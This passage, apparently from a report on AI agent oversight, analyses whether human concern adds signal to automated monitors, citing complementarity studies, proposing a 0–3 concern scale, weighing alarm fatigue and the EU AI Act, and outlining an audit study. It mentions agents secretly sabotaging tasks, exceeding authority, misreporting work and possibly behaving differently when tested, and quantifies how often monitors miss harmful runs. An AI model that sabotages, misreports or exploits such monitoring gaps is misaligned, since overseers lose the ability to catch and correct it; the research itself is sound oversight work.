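Participants in these experiments also rarely had a chance to learn from feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions where participants were told the right answer after each case. In those conditions, the combination did slightly better than the better party alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). In the others it did slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Explanations seemed to do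 harm without feedback (−0.31) and possibly some good with it (0.30). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain these results.

Berger and colleagues also say that combinations reliably do better when people and AI judge independently and a statistical formula merges their answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, that using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than relying on either alone.

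Two larger studies that build on that work were less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions that included spotting deception. Choosing between the human and AI answers based on confidence gave the right answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them.

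*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of monitoring agents. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, some of which asked whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12.7% of items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

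No method for choosing between the answers came close to that. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best method for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better member of the pair alone.

The 78.0% target is too optimistic, because some of the 12.7% must be luck. On yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would be right on about half of those the AI got wrong. The researchers also left out tasks on which AI models scored above 70%. The participants were paid online raters who knew only what the screen showed about the agent's task, unlike a user who gave the agent its instructions.

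Not knowing whether to believe the person or the AI is less of a problem for an alarm system than for a system that must give one answer, because an alarm system can send the disagreement to a reviewer. This takes the reviewer's time, and it helps little if the reviewer can't tell which is right either.

### How much do people and models overlap?

Data from Shi and colleagues also allow a rough correction to the worked example. People were right on 62.5% of all items but on only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong, so their errors were partly correlated with Sonnet's. If human concern about agents were weaker by the same proportion on the monitor's misses, people would notice about 18% of those misses instead of 30%, and concern would add 3 or 4 catches instead of 6. This would still be better than lowering the threshold.

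When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before deciding, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a drop of that size, concern would add about 2 catches in the example, no more than the lower threshold adds. The comparison between groups wasn't randomised, and quiz answers aren't the same as unease about an agent, so these numbers show only the likely direction and rough size of the effect.

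The same study found that a second AI model's errors overlap more with the first model's than people's errors do. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. But a second model can read all 100,000 runs, so it might still catch more in total than people who see 2% of them.

### Designing the trigger

A concern button that says only "report a problem" loses information. Even the lowest levels of the Mayo nurses' scale helped to predict transfers. A scale for people who watch agents could tie each level to a response:

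| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I looked, and nothing seems wrong | None |
| 1 | Something is odd, but I would carry on | The system records it and moves the run up the queue |
| 2 | Someone should check this | The agent pauses before its next irreversible action, and a reviewer replies within a set time |
| 3 | Stop | The agent pauses now, and the on-call team looks at once |

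Silence shouldn't count as 0, because a user who was looking at another window has given no opinion. Treating silence as reassurance would make the records useless for measuring how much concern helps.

The system should ask for this rating before it shows the monitor's verdict. The strongest reason is that people made fewer corrections after they saw Sonnet's answers. AI assistance also affected judgements about agents. People recognised 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with one kind of AI assistance and 84.9% with the other. Shi and colleagues propose asking for people's judgement first but haven't tested it. This order has no drawback when the monitor checks a run after it ends, but a block on a dangerous command can't wait for the user's opinion.

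After the rating, the screen should show evidence more prominently than conclusions. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker when they saw its labels, confidence and explanations, and relied on it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. For an agent, the evidence would be a list of the files it changed, the credentials it used and the messages it sent.

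Clear warning signs often went unanswered in both the MERIT trial and the run-up to the Hugging Face break-in, so a level 2 or 3 rating should go to a named person who has the authority to stop the agent. That person must reply by a deadline and record the reason for the decision. If the reply is "carry on", the person who raised the concern should be able to ask a different team, as under Martha's Rule. The person who raised the concern should also be told what the review concluded, because studies with feedback had better results, which suggests that people may learn when to distrust an AI if they are told the answer.

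Companies shouldn't punish people for raising concerns that turn out to be unfounded. In the worked example, only 6 of the 204 runs that worried a person but not the monitor were harmful, so even a person who adds real signal is wrong about 33 of every 34 such runs. Anyone whose manager counted those errors against them would soon stop reporting. No trial has tested this for AI agents, but with error rates like these it is hard to see how a blame-based system could work. A reviewer can still tell someone privately that most of their reports concern a harmless behavior the agent repeats.

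The response to an alarm should begin with a reversible pause, so that false alarms do less harm. If each check takes five minutes, the 198 extra false alarms per 100,000 runs would take about 16 hours to check, or nearly three hours for each extra problem caught. Deleting the agent's work each time would be far more wasteful. Some tasks, such as moving a database between servers, are safe to pause only at certain points. The software around the agent must be able to identify those points, and it should enforce the pause itself instead of relying on the agent to comply.

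Outsiders also need a way to report concerns. They may see harm from runs that no user or reviewer watched, so their reports extend coverage in a way that adding internal reviewers can't. An agent's emails and web requests could carry a contact address and a code that identifies the run, so that the company could match a complaint about a strange form entry to a transcript. An outsider's report should normally lead to a review rather than an automatic stop, because otherwise a competitor or prankster could shut down agents at will. Several similar reports from unconnected people should get a faster response.

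Most people who feel uneasy won't press a button to report it, but they may behave differently. CONCERN inferred nurses' concern from their charting, and an agent's software could infer users' concern from interruptions and re-checks. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as interrupting more often when something seems unusual. But most interruptions have other causes, so a better guide may be more specific behaviour, such as switching approvals back on mid-session, undoing the agent's last change or opening a log the user normally ignores. Nobody seems to have tested whether these behaviours predict harm.

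Inferred concern should have its own score, so that the monitor doesn't absorb it in the way the sepsis model absorbed doctors' suspicions.

### Alarm fatigue, delay and false comfort

More alarms mean more work for reviewers, who may stop taking them seriously. In the worked example, letting concern raise alarms increases the number of runs to review by about 19%, from 1,079 to 1,283, and reduces the share that are harmful from 7.4% to 6.7%. The monitor causes most of the fatigue, but only 3% of the runs flagged by concern alone are harmful, and curl's volunteers ended their reward scheme when the share of genuine reports fell below 5%. A company might need to limit how many reports it promises to answer quickly, and choose them by level.

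The fatigue that Anthropic describes comes from prompts that users have to answer before the agent can continue. A button that users press only when they are concerned avoids these interruptions, but the company then loses the ratings of 0 (no concern). It could collect some of those ratings by asking users about a small random sample of runs.

Delay is a more serious objection for irreversible actions. An agent can send an email or delete a file before a person has time to become uneasy, so people can't be the main defence against such actions. Shi and colleagues also found that spending much more time on an item didn't consistently make people more accurate, so slowing every agent down for human checks may not improve safety much. Automated blocks should handle actions that can't be undone. Human concern is better suited to problems that build up over a run or come to light afterwards.

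Companies should worry most that a concern button may reassure everyone without catching any problems. Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when a pause button or an approval prompt looks like supervision but the user lacks what they need to act on it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They argue that users must understand the system, see its actions and have control over it to intervene effectively, and that developers tend to supply the buttons and neglect the rest. The user may then take the blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing.

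In the example's 2% case, human oversight is nominal. A company could truthfully say that people watch its agents and can stop them at any time, but their oversight would catch one extra harmful run in about 830,000. Companies that claim human oversight should say what share of runs a person looks at and how many harmful runs people have found that the monitor missed.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

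European law doesn't require those numbers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It doesn't apply to agents outside the high-risk categories, probably including many coding agents.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They are also expected to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The evidence that people correct fewer errors after seeing an AI's answer suggests that awareness alone may not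 be enough.

Article 14 gives people the power to act on concern, but it doesn't require concern to trigger a review, set a deadline for a response or create a channel for outsiders. It also contains a version of the rule that human and machine must agree. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt where the law considers this disproportionate.) The rule makes sense there because the main danger is acting on a false match, but it would be a poor way to detect harmful agents, since the main danger then is failing to notice a harmful agent.

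An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

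### A study that a deployer could run

A company that runs agents could find out for itself whether concern adds signal. Exact matching of the kind ExpertTest relies on is hopeless for long transcripts, but matching on the monitor's score is feasible. When Alur and colleagues did this with the bleeding patients, physicians' decisions still predicted harm at most scores, including those just above and just below the recommended threshold for admission. The equivalent study of agents could work like this:

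1. Define a harmful run in advance, for example as one in which the agent exceeds its authority, destroys something the user wanted or misreports what it did. Have users write down what they want before the run begins.
2. Save the monitor's score before anyone expresses concern, so that it can't reflect the user's complaints.
3. Ask for a rating from 0 to 3 before showing the monitor's verdict, and record whether the person had looked at the run.
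4. For each run that the monitor passed but a person was concerned about, pick five runs of the same kind of task with nearly the same score, where the person looked and wasn't concerned.
5. Mix these with a random sample of all runs. Give them to auditors who don't know the score, the rating or why each run is in the pile.

The auditors should see each transcript only up to the moment when the person raised the concern, and the matching runs should end at a similar point. Otherwise the user's complaint will reveal which runs raised concern. Stopping the agent also hides whether it would have done harm. Researchers, unlike hospitals, can investigate this by restarting the agent from a saved state in an isolated copy of its environment and letting it continue. They should do this several times for each run because the agent may not make the same choice each time. It may also behave differently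 if it suspects a test.

In the worked example, auditors would read 204 runs that worried a person but triggered no alarm, and 1,020 matching runs that did neither. They should find about 6 harmful runs in the first group and probably none in the second. That would be strong evidence that human concern adds signal, and it would require auditing about 1% of the runs.

The study would be much worse at measuring how many of the harmful runs the monitor misses are caught by people. Only 14 of the 98,717 runs that the monitor didn't flag and no person worried about are harmful, so auditors would have to read about 70,000 of them to find 10. A company could pool several years of data or plant harmful runs, though people may not notice real problems as often as planted ones.

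Auditors should also read about 200 runs that scored just below the monitor's threshold, under the same blind conditions. If the bell-curve assumption holds, about 2 of those would be harmful, compared with 6 of the 204 that worried a person. If a company instead found more harmful runs just below the threshold than among those that worried a person, it would do better to lower the threshold than to use reviewers' time on people's concerns.
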